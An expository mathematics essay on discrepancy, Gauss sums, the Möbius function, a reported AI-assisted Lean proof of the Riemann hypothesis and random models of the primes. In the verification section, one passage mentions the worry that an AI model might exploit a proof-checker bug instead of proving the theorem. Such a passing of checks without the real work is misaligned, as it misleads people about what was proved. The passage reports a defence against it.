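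Finally, they move all the mass back to the parents. Mass on level 0 may have only one parent. This mass is at most two thirds of the total and moves by 3v or −3v, so it shifts the mean by av for some a between −2 and 2. Mass on level 1 can be divided between its two parents in any proportion, which allows a further shift of bv for any b between −1 and 1. They can therefore always make the total shift exactly +v or −v.

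Karingula and Lovett start with a distribution whose coordinates are independent and each concentrated toward zero. When they calculate how much a shift by v changes this distribution, the cross terms between coordinates vanish by symmetry, as in the variance of a random sum. The bound on the change is therefore proportional to the length of v rather than the sum of the sizes of its entries, and it does not depend on the number of dimensions. The vectors can be related in any way.

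A stronger form of the conjecture, that signs can be chosen to keep every partial sum ±v₁ ± … ± v_k within a fixed limit, is false. Hollom presents Shiva Kintali's construction of sequences of vectors in d dimensions for which every choice of signs produces a partial sum with a coordinate of size at least a constant times √(log d). Each step forces two coordinates to reach size a at the same time, then rotates their plane by 45 degrees so that one coordinate reaches √2·a. But each step also raises the dimension from d to 2d², so the bound grows slowly with dimension.

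### Finding a coloring and ruling one out

Spencer suspected that no efficient algorithm could find the colorings in his theorem. Bansal found one in 2010, but the proof that it works relied on the earlier existence argument. Shachar Lovett and Raghu Meka later found a simpler algorithm with a self-contained proof.

Lovett and Meka's algorithm is a random walk that starts with all colors at zero and takes small steps. When a color reaches +1 or −1, the algorithm freezes it. When a set's total reaches its limit, a constant times √n, the algorithm allows only steps that leave this total unchanged. Each step averages zero given the earlier ones, so few totals reach their limits and the walk can still move in many directions. As it moves, the squared length of the coloring tends to grow with every step, but it can't exceed n, so a constant fraction of the colors must eventually freeze. The algorithm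 then starts again on the points whose colors haven't frozen.

*Vector Balancing in Polynomial Time* (2026) gave the first efficient algorithm with a constant bound for the Komlós problem. Akbas and Sra reduced the constant to 37.54 with an algorithm that takes about n⁴ operations, plus the time to read the input. They note that the steps their proof allows are far too small for practical use.

Choosing signs this way can also reduce rounding errors in a neural network. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 weights, each halfway between two values that a coarser number format can represent. Rounding a weight up or down amounts to choosing a sign. Measure errors in units of half the spacing between the format's values, and consider 100 inputs with entries of size at most 1. Applying the union bound to random rounding shows that some choice of signs gives an error of at most 326 on every input. The linear-algebra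 method of Beck and Fiala keeps all 100 errors at zero until at most 100 weights are undecided. Applying the same random rounding argument to those weights shows that some choice gives errors of at most 33. This guarantee covers only the 100 chosen inputs, and errors on others may be much larger.

Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish set systems of discrepancy zero from those of discrepancy of order √n. So if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm will sometimes return a coloring with discrepancy of order √n even though a perfectly balanced one exists.

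A coloring is a short certificate that the discrepancy is small, but showing that it is large requires ruling out all 2ⁿ colorings. One certificate of large discrepancy is the smallest singular value σ of the matrix A. Since ‖Ax‖ is at least σ√n for every coloring x, some total must have size at least σ. For a Hadamard matrix, σ is √n, so the discrepancy is at least √n. For a random square sign matrix, σ is close to zero, so this certificate is useless. Yet when n = 1,024, the expected number of colorings with all totals at most 20 in size is below one billionth, so almost every such matrix has discrepancy above 20. If short certificates always existed for large discrepancy, the result of Charikar, Newman and Nikolov would imply NP = coNP.

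### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In the 1930s, Paul Erdős asked whether each positive integer n can be given a sign xₙ, either +1 or −1, so that the sums along multiples, x_d + x_2d + … + x_kd, all stay within a single fixed limit in absolute value, for every d and k.

For the limit 1, every coloring fails by length 12. We may assume x₁ = +1. Along the multiples of any d, the signs must cancel in consecutive pairs, since otherwise a sum would reach 2 in absolute value. So x₂ = −1, x₄ = +1, x₃ = −1, x₆ = +1, x₅ = −1, x₁₀ = +1 and x₉ = −1. The multiples of 3 now give x₁₂ = −x₉ = +1, but the multiples of 2 give x₁₂ = −x₁₀ = −1.

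The limit 2 takes far more work. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa translated the problem into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. It found a coloring of length 1,160, which anyone can check by computing about 8,400 sums. It also proved that no such coloring of length 1,161 exists. The proof took up about 13 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with a list of all 2¹¹⁶¹ colorings but far too long for a person to read.

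For larger limits, the colorings can be very long. One example has xₙ = +1 if the last nonzero digit of n in base 3 is 1, and xₙ = −1 if it is 2. The sum of the first k signs equals the number of 1s in the base-3 digits of k, so it never exceeds 9 for k up to 10,000. The coloring is also completely multiplicative, meaning that x_ab = x_a·x_b, so the sum of the signs at the first k multiples of d is x_d times the sum of the first k signs. All these sums up to 10,000 are therefore at most 9 in size, whereas 10,000 random signs would typically have a total of about 100 in size.

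In 2015, Terence Tao proved in a paper of ordinary length that every coloring eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Polymath5, an online collaboration, had shown that it was enough to study completely multiplicative sequences whose terms are complex numbers of size 1. Tao combined this reduction with new results about how such sequences correlate with shifted copies of themselves. The proof covers all limits at once because it uses the multiplicative structure instead of searching through colorings. It does not determine the exact length at which a given limit fails, so the figure of 1,161 still depends on the computer proof.

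## The Möbius function and the Riemann hypothesis

Multiplicative structure also gives short proofs of square-root cancellation for some fixed sums with nothing random in them. Gauss sums are the simplest example.

### Gauss and Kloosterman sums

Take the prime 101. For n from 1 to 100, let χ(n) be +1 if n has the same remainder as some square on division by 101, and −1 if it doesn't. This function, the Legendre symbol, is multiplicative: χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). Write e(n) for e^(2πin/101), a point on the unit circle in the complex plane. The Gauss sum

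G = χ(1)e(1) + χ(2)e(2) + … + χ(100)e(100)

has 100 terms of size 1, so the triangle inequality limits it to 100. Its size is exactly √101, or about 10.

To prove this, expand |G|² as the sum of χ(a)χ(b)e(a − b) over all a and b from 1 to 100. For a given b, each a equals bc modulo 101 for exactly one c, and then χ(a)χ(b) = χ(b)²χ(c) = χ(c). So |G|² is the sum over c of

χ(c) · [e(b(c − 1)) added up over b = 1, …, 100].

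When c = 1, the bracket equals 100. For any other c, it is the sum of every 101st root of unity except 1, which is −1. Half of the χ(c) are +1 and half are −1, so the ones with c ≠ 1 also add up to −1. Therefore |G|² = 100 + (−1)(−1) = 101.

In the variance calculation for random signs, the cross terms vanished only on average. Here the 9,900 cross terms add up to exactly 1. The same proof works for every odd prime, however large, including 100-digit primes, which have too many terms for anyone to add up.

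A Kloosterman sum replaces χ(n)e(n) with e(an + bn′), where n′ is the inverse of n modulo p, the number for which nn′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The substitution above does not evaluate this sum. Hendrik Kloosterman proved a bound of order p^(3/4) in 1926, and André Weil proved in 1948 that the sum is at most 2√p in size if p divides neither a nor b. For p = 101, Weil's bound is about 20.

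Weil's bound follows from his theorem on the number of points on curves over finite number systems, known as the Riemann hypothesis for curves. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov introduced a more elementary method. To count N points, he constructed a nonzero function that vanishes at each of them to order m, as (t − 1)^m does at t = 1. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with their orders, so N ≤ D/m. A lower bound on N requires further work. The original Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

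### The Möbius function as a sequence of coin flips

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(12) = 0 and μ(30) = −1, because 30 = 2·3·5. The running total of μ is M(x) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(x).

About 61% of integers have a nonzero Möbius value, including 6,083 of the first 10,000. If independent coin flips decided the signs of these values, their sum M(10,000) would typically be about 78 in size, but it is actually −23. At 10 billion, the coin-flip estimate is about 78,000 and the actual sum is −33,722.

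The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. It extends naturally to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

Because every integer factors uniquely into primes, ζ(s) is the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p. Its reciprocal is the product of the factors 1 − p^(−s), and multiplying them out gives

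1/ζ(s) = μ(1) + μ(2)/2^s + μ(3)/3^s + …

A zero of ζ with real part β makes the left side infinite, which forces M(x) to be nearly as large as x^β for arbitrarily large x. Conversely, if no zero has a real part above 1/2, then for every ε > 0 there is a constant C, depending only on ε, such that |M(x)| ≤ C·x^(1/2+ε) for all x ≥ 1. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to square-root cancellation in M(x), up to factors smaller than any positive power of x.

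Until November 2026, nobody had proved such a bound with any exponent below 1, even 0.999. The coin-flip estimate takes one line, but it is not obviously trustworthy, because the signs are not independent. The values of μ at the 1,229 primes up to 10,000 determine all 6,083 signs, since μ(6) = μ(2)μ(3) for example, just as 13 coins determined 8,191 parities. Multiplicative signs need not produce square-root cancellation. A multiplicative function that equals +1 at every prime has no cancellation, while the base-3 coloring from the Erdős discrepancy problem cancels almost completely.

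### Random multiplicative signs

We can keep the multiplicative structure and make only the values at primes random. A fair coin toss gives each prime a sign, +1 or −1. We let f(n) be the product of the signs of n's prime factors, or 0 if the square of a prime divides n. If m and n are different and f(m) and f(n) are both nonzero, some prime divides exactly one of m and n, so f(m)f(n) averages to zero. The sum of f(n) up to x therefore has variance about 0.61x, the same as if the signs of the nonzero values were independent.

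Harper proved that the average size of this total is nevertheless smaller than √x by a factor of order (log log x)^(1/4). If the signs of the small primes are held fixed, the signs of the large primes act as independent signs with unequal weights, and the variance of the total depends on the small primes' signs. This variance is usually below its average and occasionally far above it. As with the parities, rare outcomes contribute much of the average of the squared total, so the typical total is smaller than the overall variance suggests.

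The effect is very weak. The factor (log log x)^(1/4) is about 1.5 at x = 10¹⁰⁰ and reaches 2 only when x has nearly four million digits. The exponent remains 1/2, so the multiplicative structure does not undermine the coin-flip argument for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why the Mertens conjecture failed

In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) up to 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for every x > 1. This would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but it is a much stronger claim because it does not allow the factor x^ε.

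The Mertens conjecture, that the sum of the Möbius function up to x never exceeds √x in size, was already implausible under a random model. If the function's nonzero values were independent random signs, the total at any given large x would exceed √x in size with probability about 20%. Totals at widely separated values of x, such as 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², would be nearly independent, so one of them should eventually exceed the bound. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of independent signs exceeds every fixed multiple of √x infinitely often.

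Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a value of x where it fails. The conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis, so they could assume that the zeros have real part 1/2. M(x)/√x is then a sum of waves in log x, one for each pair of zeros 1/2 ± it, with frequency t. The first pair has t ≈ 14.13, and its wave has a height of about 0.18. Later waves are mostly lower, but the heights add up to infinity.

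Odlyzko and te Riele computed 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits. They then used an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, published three years earlier, to find values of log x at which many of the largest waves are near their peaks at once. They concluded that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for some arbitrarily large x and falls below −1.009 for others. In 1987 János Pintz proved that the first failure occurs before e^(3.21×10⁶⁴).

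The triangle inequality is a better guide here than it was for coin flips. The frequencies t are expected to have no exact arithmetic relation to one another, and Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that if they have none, the waves line up well enough to make M(x)/√x unbounded. Yet Greg Hurst found in 2016 that M(x) stays within √x from x = 200 to 10¹⁶, which independent signs would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing. The coin-flip model gives the right exponent and correctly predicts that Mertens's conjecture fails, but it predicts the failure far too early.

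### From a one-sided bound to the hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like ζ(s) whose terms have an extra factor χ(n), where χ is a repeating multiplicative pattern such as the Legendre symbol.

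The core of the proof is a bound on a sum over primes, not on M(x). Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. A guide to the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), uses the remainder

R(x) = [Λ(n)(x/n − 1) added up over n ≤ x] − x log x + (1 + γ)x,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The last two terms cancel the main growth of the sum. At x = 10,000, the sum is about 76,330, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that R(x) is within 5 of log 2π, about 1.84.

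A zero of ζ at β + it contributes a wave to R(x) whose height grows like x^β. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough to show that R(x) is at most of order x^(1/2+ε) for every ε > 0. No lower bound is needed, because a zero with β > 1/2 would push R(x) far above zero as well as far below it.

If R(x) ≤ x^θ for all large x, then f(x) = x^θ − R(x) is never negative there. For s = σ + it, the integral of f(x)x^(−s−1) over x is at most as large in absolute value as the same integral with t = 0, because x^(−it) has absolute value 1. If ζ had a zero at β + it with β > θ, the first integral would grow without limit as s approached the zero from the right. The integral at t = 0 would then also grow without limit, which would require a zero at the real number β. But ζ has no real zeros between 0 and 1. A 1905 lemma of Edmund Landau makes this argument rigorous. The argument rules out every zero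 with real part greater than θ, and the symmetry of the nontrivial zeros about the line with real part 1/2 then rules out those with real part less than 1 − θ.

The proof in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) bounds a more complicated sum. It restricts n to one residue class and multiplies Λ(n) by 1 − χ_d(n), where χ_d is a pattern of signs determined by a prime d. This factor removes the terms with χ_d(n) = +1 and doubles those with χ_d(n) = −1. The remainder, multiplied by x to match the scale of R(x), is at most of order x^(1/2+δ) for every δ > 0. The weights also introduce waves from other L-functions, which could obscure the wave from the zero that Liu wants to exclude, so Liu chooses d so that these other functions have no zeros in the relevant region.

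### Where the proof gets its square root

Liu gets the bound on the primes by comparing two estimates of a determinant. The determinant measures the volume spanned by a large family of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. The proof uses a chain of m theta lifts, where m is the smallest power of two that is at least √x. Each theta lift turns an automorphic form on one space into an automorphic form on another.

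Call the prime remainder 𝓡, after a suitable rescaling and small corrections. For each form in the family, the logarithm of the determinant is at most A − m𝓡 + L, where A is a normalization and L an error term. For the lower bound, Liu uses the product formula, a generalization of the fact that a nonzero whole number has size at least 1. If we treat two nearly equal dimensions in the argument as equal, the comparison is

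A − 3L − 2I ≤ A − m𝓡 + L,

where I is another error term. A cancels, leaving m𝓡 ≤ 4L + 2I. The errors on the right are small enough that dividing by m, which is between √x and 2√x, gives the required bound. If 𝓡 is very negative, the inequality holds automatically, so the argument provides no lower bound.

This resembles Stepanov's inequality mN ≤ D, with the length of the chain in place of the order of vanishing. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, notes that Alpöge set out to transfer Stepanov's method and was struck by the chain length √x. The proof therefore obtains the square root without showing that the signs of μ(n) are independent, or nearly so. Any pattern among the primes strong enough to produce a larger wave would make a determinant smaller than arithmetic allows, so the proof excludes all such patterns at once without describing any of them.

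### Seventeen million lines, checked in a day

Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper explaining the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the files, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

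*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of the exported proof as 61.6 gigabytes, nearly five times that of the computer proof about colorings of length 1,161. The proof is far too long for anyone to read, but one checker, nanoda, checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

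A bug in a proof checker could let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who wrote the checker con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, assuming only set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

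### How short can the proof be?

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a rewriting by Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, in about 76,000 lines for the compact edition and 300,000 for the readable one. These figures count only code. Including comments and blank lines, the sizes are:

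| Version | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 175,187 | 17,374,215 |
| Volunteers' consolidated version, 25 November | 47,885 | 14,583,569 |
| Readable rewriting | 802 | 478,591 |
| Compact rewriting | 792 | 112,827 |

The compact edition is about 154 times shorter than the original on the same measure. Rubinstein's team checked it with six kernels, the core programs that verify each step, and all six accepted it. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The new version takes one or two hours on a 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory.

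Deleting unused parts could not have achieved this. In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) traced definitions and theorems from the volunteers' version to the readable rewriting. Deleting everything that the main theorems don't depend on would have removed only 2.8% of the lines in the volunteers' definitions and theorems. Of the 26,018 definitions and theorems in the rewriting, only 47 matched one in the volunteers' version by name and statement. Definitions and theorems averaged about 13.6 lines in both versions, but the volunteers' version had 33 times as many.

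Alpöge had made little effort to be brief. He later said that the note's figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the material "is unnecessary in the end".

The length of the first proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest, and here that limit fell by a factor of 154 in five days. The gap between a one-line coin-flip estimate and a proof of 17 million lines therefore greatly overstated how much longer a proof had to be. The remaining gap is large, since the compact edition also relies on Mathlib. Nobody has a useful lower limit, because proving one would mean ruling out every shorter proof.

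### What the written accounts derive

Several mathematicians soon began to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft written with AI models, covers only ζ. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound, called (M), on a weighted sum over prime powers, and from two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the patterns χ in Dirichlet L-functions. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

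*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shortens the route from the prime bound to the hypothesis. The argument needs only a one-sided average of a weighted prime sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, ..., because these values are still enough to detect every zero with real part above 1/2. But Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound that this average requires.

Liu proves both parts, following Sernau's arrangement and citing only published mathematics, not the Lean code. The proof is nearly 700 pages long, and the step from the determinant estimate to the location of the zeros takes about seven of them. Holtz shortens that step, which makes the logic easier to follow but barely affects the total length. Making the proof substantially shorter would require a shorter proof of the one-sided bound.

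### Square-root conjectures beyond this proof

Liu reports that two preprints of 29 November, one by Liu and one by AxiomMath, extend the result to the zeta functions of totally real and CM fields, two large classes of number systems. Neither class includes the field obtained by adding the cube root of 2 to the rational numbers, so the preprints do not prove the corresponding hypothesis for its zeta function.

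Other square-root conjectures are not known to follow from the Riemann hypothesis. One is the Gauss circle problem, which concerns the error in approximating the number of points with integer coordinates inside a circle of radius r by πr². The error comes from the unit squares that the circle cuts. Their number is proportional to r, and each contributes an error of at most 1. If these errors cancel like random ones, their total is about √r. The conjecture is that the total is O(r^(1/2+ε)) for every ε > 0.

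For primes in arithmetic progressions, the generalized Riemann hypothesis can fall short of square-root cancellation. It implies that the number of primes up to x that leave a given remainder on division by q differs from the expected count by at most about √x, apart from logarithmic factors. But only about x/q integers up to x leave that remainder, so the coin-flip estimate is √(x/q). Hugh Montgomery conjectured that the error is about that size, up to a factor of x^ε. For x = 10¹² and q = 10⁶, the coin-flip estimate is 1,000. The bound from the hypothesis is about a million, which is useless because the progression contains only a million integers.

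## The random model of the primes and where it fails

The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the number of primes up to x can differ from its expected value. It does not settle finer questions, such as how often two primes differ by 2 or how long a run of integers without primes can be. Mathematicians predict the answers by treating the primes as a random set.

### Cramér's model

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln x of the integers near x is prime, or roughly 7% near a million. In 1936 Harald Cramér used this density to model the primes as a random set that includes each integer n ≥ 3 with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, note that by Hoeffding's inequality, the number of members up to x is within about √x of its expected value, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. The same statement about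 the actual primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

For n near N, the model includes both n and n + 2 with probability 1/ln²N. It therefore predicts about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and other mathematicians soon lowered the bound to 246. *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026, and that AI systems reached 212 and then 186 on 3 September.

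The model also predicts the size of the largest gaps. After a member near x, the next h integers are all missing with probability (1 − 1/ln x)^h, or about e^(−h/ln x). There are about x/ln x members up to x, so the expected number of gaps longer than h falls to one when h is about (ln x)(ln x − ln ln x). For very large x this is close to ln²x, and Cramér suggested that the largest prime gaps have that size.

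In tables up to 10¹⁸, the ratio of the largest gap to ln²x peaks at 0.92, for a gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. The more precise formula gives 1,105 there. The proved bounds are far larger. Cramér showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies a bound of order √x·ln x. Up to a constant factor, this bound is around 10⁵² for x = 10¹⁰⁰, while the model's largest gap is about 50,000.

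### Divisibility by small primes

The model also predicts about N/ln²N pairs of primes n and n + 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, parity raises the predicted count. The numbers n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, rather than a quarter of the time as independence would imply, so the prediction must be doubled.

Every other prime p requires a smaller correction. It divides neither n nor n + 2 unless n leaves remainder 0 or p − 2, so the probability is 1 − 2/p. Independence would give (1 − 1/p)². Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, multiplies the prediction by the ratio of the two for each prime:

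| Prime p | Chance that p divides neither number | Chance under independence | Correction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 0.938 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 0.972 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 0.99 | 1.354 |

The product converges to 2C₂ ≈ 1.3203, where C₂ ≈ 0.6602 is the twin prime constant. Summing 1/ln²n estimates the actual counts more accurately than N/ln²N. With the sum, the uncorrected model predicts about 333,500 pairs up to 100 million, and the corrected one about 440,370. The true number is 440,312, so the corrected model's error is about 55, well below the square root of the count, 664. Yet Pintz points out that nobody can disprove even the uncorrected formula.

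The same calculation works for any pattern n + h₁, …, n + h_k. If the shifts leave ν different remainders on division by p, the correction for p is (1 − ν/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k. The numbers n, n + 2 and n + 4 leave all three remainders on division by 3, so the correction for p = 3 is zero, and the only such triple of primes is 3, 5, 7. The numbers n and n + 6 leave the same remainder on division by 3, so the formula predicts that such pairs of primes are twice as common as twin primes. Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood conjectured these formulas in 1923.

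Although the model is wrong about each difference, its errors nearly cancel over all differences, because the correction factor is zero for every odd difference, above 1 for every even one, and 1 on average. Patrick Gallagher proved that the average is also 1 for patterns of any fixed size. As Soundararajan explains in *The distribution of prime numbers*, this implies that if the Hardy–Littlewood formulas hold, the gaps between neighboring primes are distributed as in Cramér's model, and a fraction e^(−c) of them exceed c times the average gap.

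### Maier's theorem

Until 1985, most mathematicians believed the model was reliable for intervals much longer than the average gap between primes. In the model, an interval of length (ln x)^λ near x has (ln x)^(λ−1) members on average, and the probability that the count is off by 1% or more is at most about e^(−c(ln x)^(λ−1)) for some constant c > 0. If λ > 2, this probability is far smaller than 1/x, so by a union bound, for large x, almost certainly no such interval near x has a count that is off by 1% or more.

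Helmut Maier proved that the primes behave differently from the random model. For every λ > 1, some intervals of length (log x)^λ near x contain too many primes by a fixed percentage and others too few, however large x becomes.

The proof starts with the survivors, meaning the integers that have no prime factor up to some limit z. Let P be the product of all the primes up to z. The numbers mP + j and j are divisible by the same primes up to z, so the pattern of survivors after every multiple of P is the same as after zero. For z = 1,000, the first million integers contain 78,331 survivors, which are 1 and the primes between 1,000 and a million. An average stretch of a million integers contains about 80,965. So the million integers after any multiple of P contain about 3% fewer survivors than average.

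This happens because divisibility by different primes is not independent among small numbers. For example, no positive integer up to a million is divisible by all of 101, 103 and 107, because their product is larger than a million.

To get from survivors to primes, Maier arranged the integers near x in a grid. Each row is an interval that starts just after a multiple of P, and each column is an arithmetic progression with common difference P. Nearly all the primes lie in the columns of survivors, spread almost evenly among them. So if the rows have 3% fewer survivors than usual, they average 3% fewer primes, and at least one row has no more primes than that average.

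Maier had to choose z carefully, because mathematicians could prove that the primes are spread evenly only for certain values of P. The generalized Riemann hypothesis would guarantee this for every P up to, say, x^(1/100). Since P is roughly e^z, z could then be as large as (ln x)/100.

As z grows, the number of survivors in an interval of length z² tends to e^γ/2 ≈ 0.89 times the usual number, where γ is Euler's constant. For length z³, the limit is about 1.005. Pintz uses a 1937 theorem of Aleksandr Buchstab that gives the limit for every length z^λ, and notes that this limit repeatedly goes above and below 1 as λ increases. We can therefore adjust z to produce either a surplus or a shortage in intervals whose length is a given power of ln x.

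These exceptions are rare. Atle Selberg showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all intervals longer than (ln x)^(2+δ), for any δ > 0, contain close to the expected number of primes.

### The largest gaps, revised

A shortage of survivors makes long gaps more likely. Suppose z is of slightly smaller order than ln x, and consider intervals of length y, about ln²x, just after multiples of P. They contain 0.89 times the usual number of survivors, so we should expect each interval to contain 0.89y/ln x primes, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−0.89y/ln x). P is smaller than any fixed power of x, so there are still enough of these intervals for the earlier calculation to apply approximately. It gives a prime-free interval of length up to ln²x/0.89, or 2e^(−γ)ln²x ≈ 1.12 ln²x. Andrew Granville concluded in 1995 that the ratio of the largest gap to ln²x should reach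 at least 1.12 in the limit, rather than 1.

We can't test this with the tables of gaps, because the shortage appears only for large z. At z = 100 there is no shortage yet, with 1,205 survivors among the first 10,000 integers against an average of about 1,203. Even z = 100 would require x far above e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³), and the tables reach only about 10¹⁸.

Banks and colleagues propose a model in which the sieve is random. For each prime p up to a cutoff, the model picks one remainder at random and deletes every integer that leaves that remainder on division by p. The sieve of Eratosthenes always uses remainder 0. The cutoff increases with n so that the density of the remaining integers is 1/ln n. With probability 1, these integers satisfy the Hardy–Littlewood formulas for patterns of limited length, with errors of about √x. Granville's earlier model, which deletes the multiples of small primes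 and then draws independently from the rest, has much larger errors because it does not sieve by larger primes.

In the new model, the size of the largest gap depends on the fewest integers that can be left in an interval of length y after choosing one remainder for each prime up to about √y and deleting the integers with that remainder. Choosing remainder 0 for every prime leaves about y/ln y. If no choice leaves substantially fewer, which many experts believe but nobody has proved, the largest gap is again about 1.12 ln²x. The best proved lower bound on the number left is only about 4y·ln ln y/ln²y, so the ratio of the gap to ln²x could still grow slowly without bound.

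### Less variation than independent draws

Cramér's model also fails for ordinary intervals. It gives the number of primes in an interval of length H near N a variance of about H/ln N. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Primes in short intervals*, conjecture that when H = N^α, for α between 0 and 1, the true variance is 1 − α times this. For intervals of length one million near 10¹², α is one half, so the conjecture gives a typical deviation of roughly 130 primes from the mean of 36,000, instead of 190. Sanchis-Lozano (2018), in *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes*, found numerical support for the smaller variance.

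The reduction comes from cross terms like those in the variance of a sum of signs. Over pairs within an interval of length H, the Hardy–Littlewood corrections average about 1 − (ln H)/H, slightly less than 1. For H = 1,000,000, the shortfall is only 14 millionths per pair on average, but the interval contains about 500 billion pairs, and their combined shortfall removes half of the variance.

Pintz describes a similar problem with the count of all primes up to x. In the model, the typical error of the expected count is about √(x/ln x). For the actual primes, the average error is only about √x/ln x if the Riemann hypothesis holds, as Cramér proved in 1920, sixteen years before he published his model. At x = 10²⁶, the model's typical error is about 1.3 trillion, but the integral of 1/ln t differs from the true number of primes by only 155 billion.

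Removing the multiples of small primes first does not solve this problem. Pintz proves that any model that draws independently from a set of candidates has too much variance unless nearly all the candidates are prime. *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (Brent, 2014) reports computations in which the corrected model fits twin primes better than the original model fits the primes.

### Independence given what is known

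Terence Tao's basic heuristic is the presumption of independence. He adds an advanced heuristic for events that have an obvious correlation but no other suspected correlation. Under it, we treat such events as conditionally independent, meaning independent once we know whatever causes the obvious correlation.

For primes, the known cause of the random model's failures is the remainders that n leaves on division by small primes. Call an integer a survivor if it has no prime factor up to z, and let W be the fraction of integers that are survivors. Every prime above z is a survivor, so a survivor near N is prime with probability about 1/(W ln N). Let V be the fraction of integers n for which both n and n + 2 are survivors. If we assume that, for such pairs, the primality of n is independent of the primality of n + 2, twin primes near N have density about V/(W² ln²N). As z increases, V/W² tends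 to 1.3203, the factor from the table. Taking into account where an interval starts relative to the multiples of P also gives Maier's irregularities and Granville's larger gaps.

A larger z uses more information but requires more computation. With z = 1, the model is Cramér's. With z = √x, the survivors between √x and x are exactly the primes, so nothing remains to be estimated, but this requires running the entire sieve. For values of z in between, assuming conditional independence gives good average counts but still too much variance.

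### Can corrections support any conclusion?

Arguments of this kind exist for many open problems. Christiano and colleagues sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing probabilistic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that an expert could find one for more than 90%. Cramér's model justifies about 30%, and a similar way of counting solutions to equations justifies about 6%.

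They warn against taking these figures too seriously. They had no formal standard for a good argument, so their expectations may have influenced their judgments, and they could not assess how often such arguments support false conclusions. Because the problems are unsolved, the survey also can't show how often the convincing arguments are right.

A skeptic might suspect that we can rescue any failed prediction by adding another correction, and the density of the primes illustrates this danger. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. Ekedahl shows in *Prime number heuristics* that treating divisibility by different primes as independent gives a probability of 2e^(−γ)/ln n, which is 12% too high. We could equally well require that no prime below n divides it, but this gives half that probability, which is 44% too low. Hardy and Littlewood thought this was enough to show that the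 argument was unsatisfactory. George Pólya suggested a cutoff of about n^0.56, which Banks and colleagues also use, but it gives the right density only because he chose it to do so.

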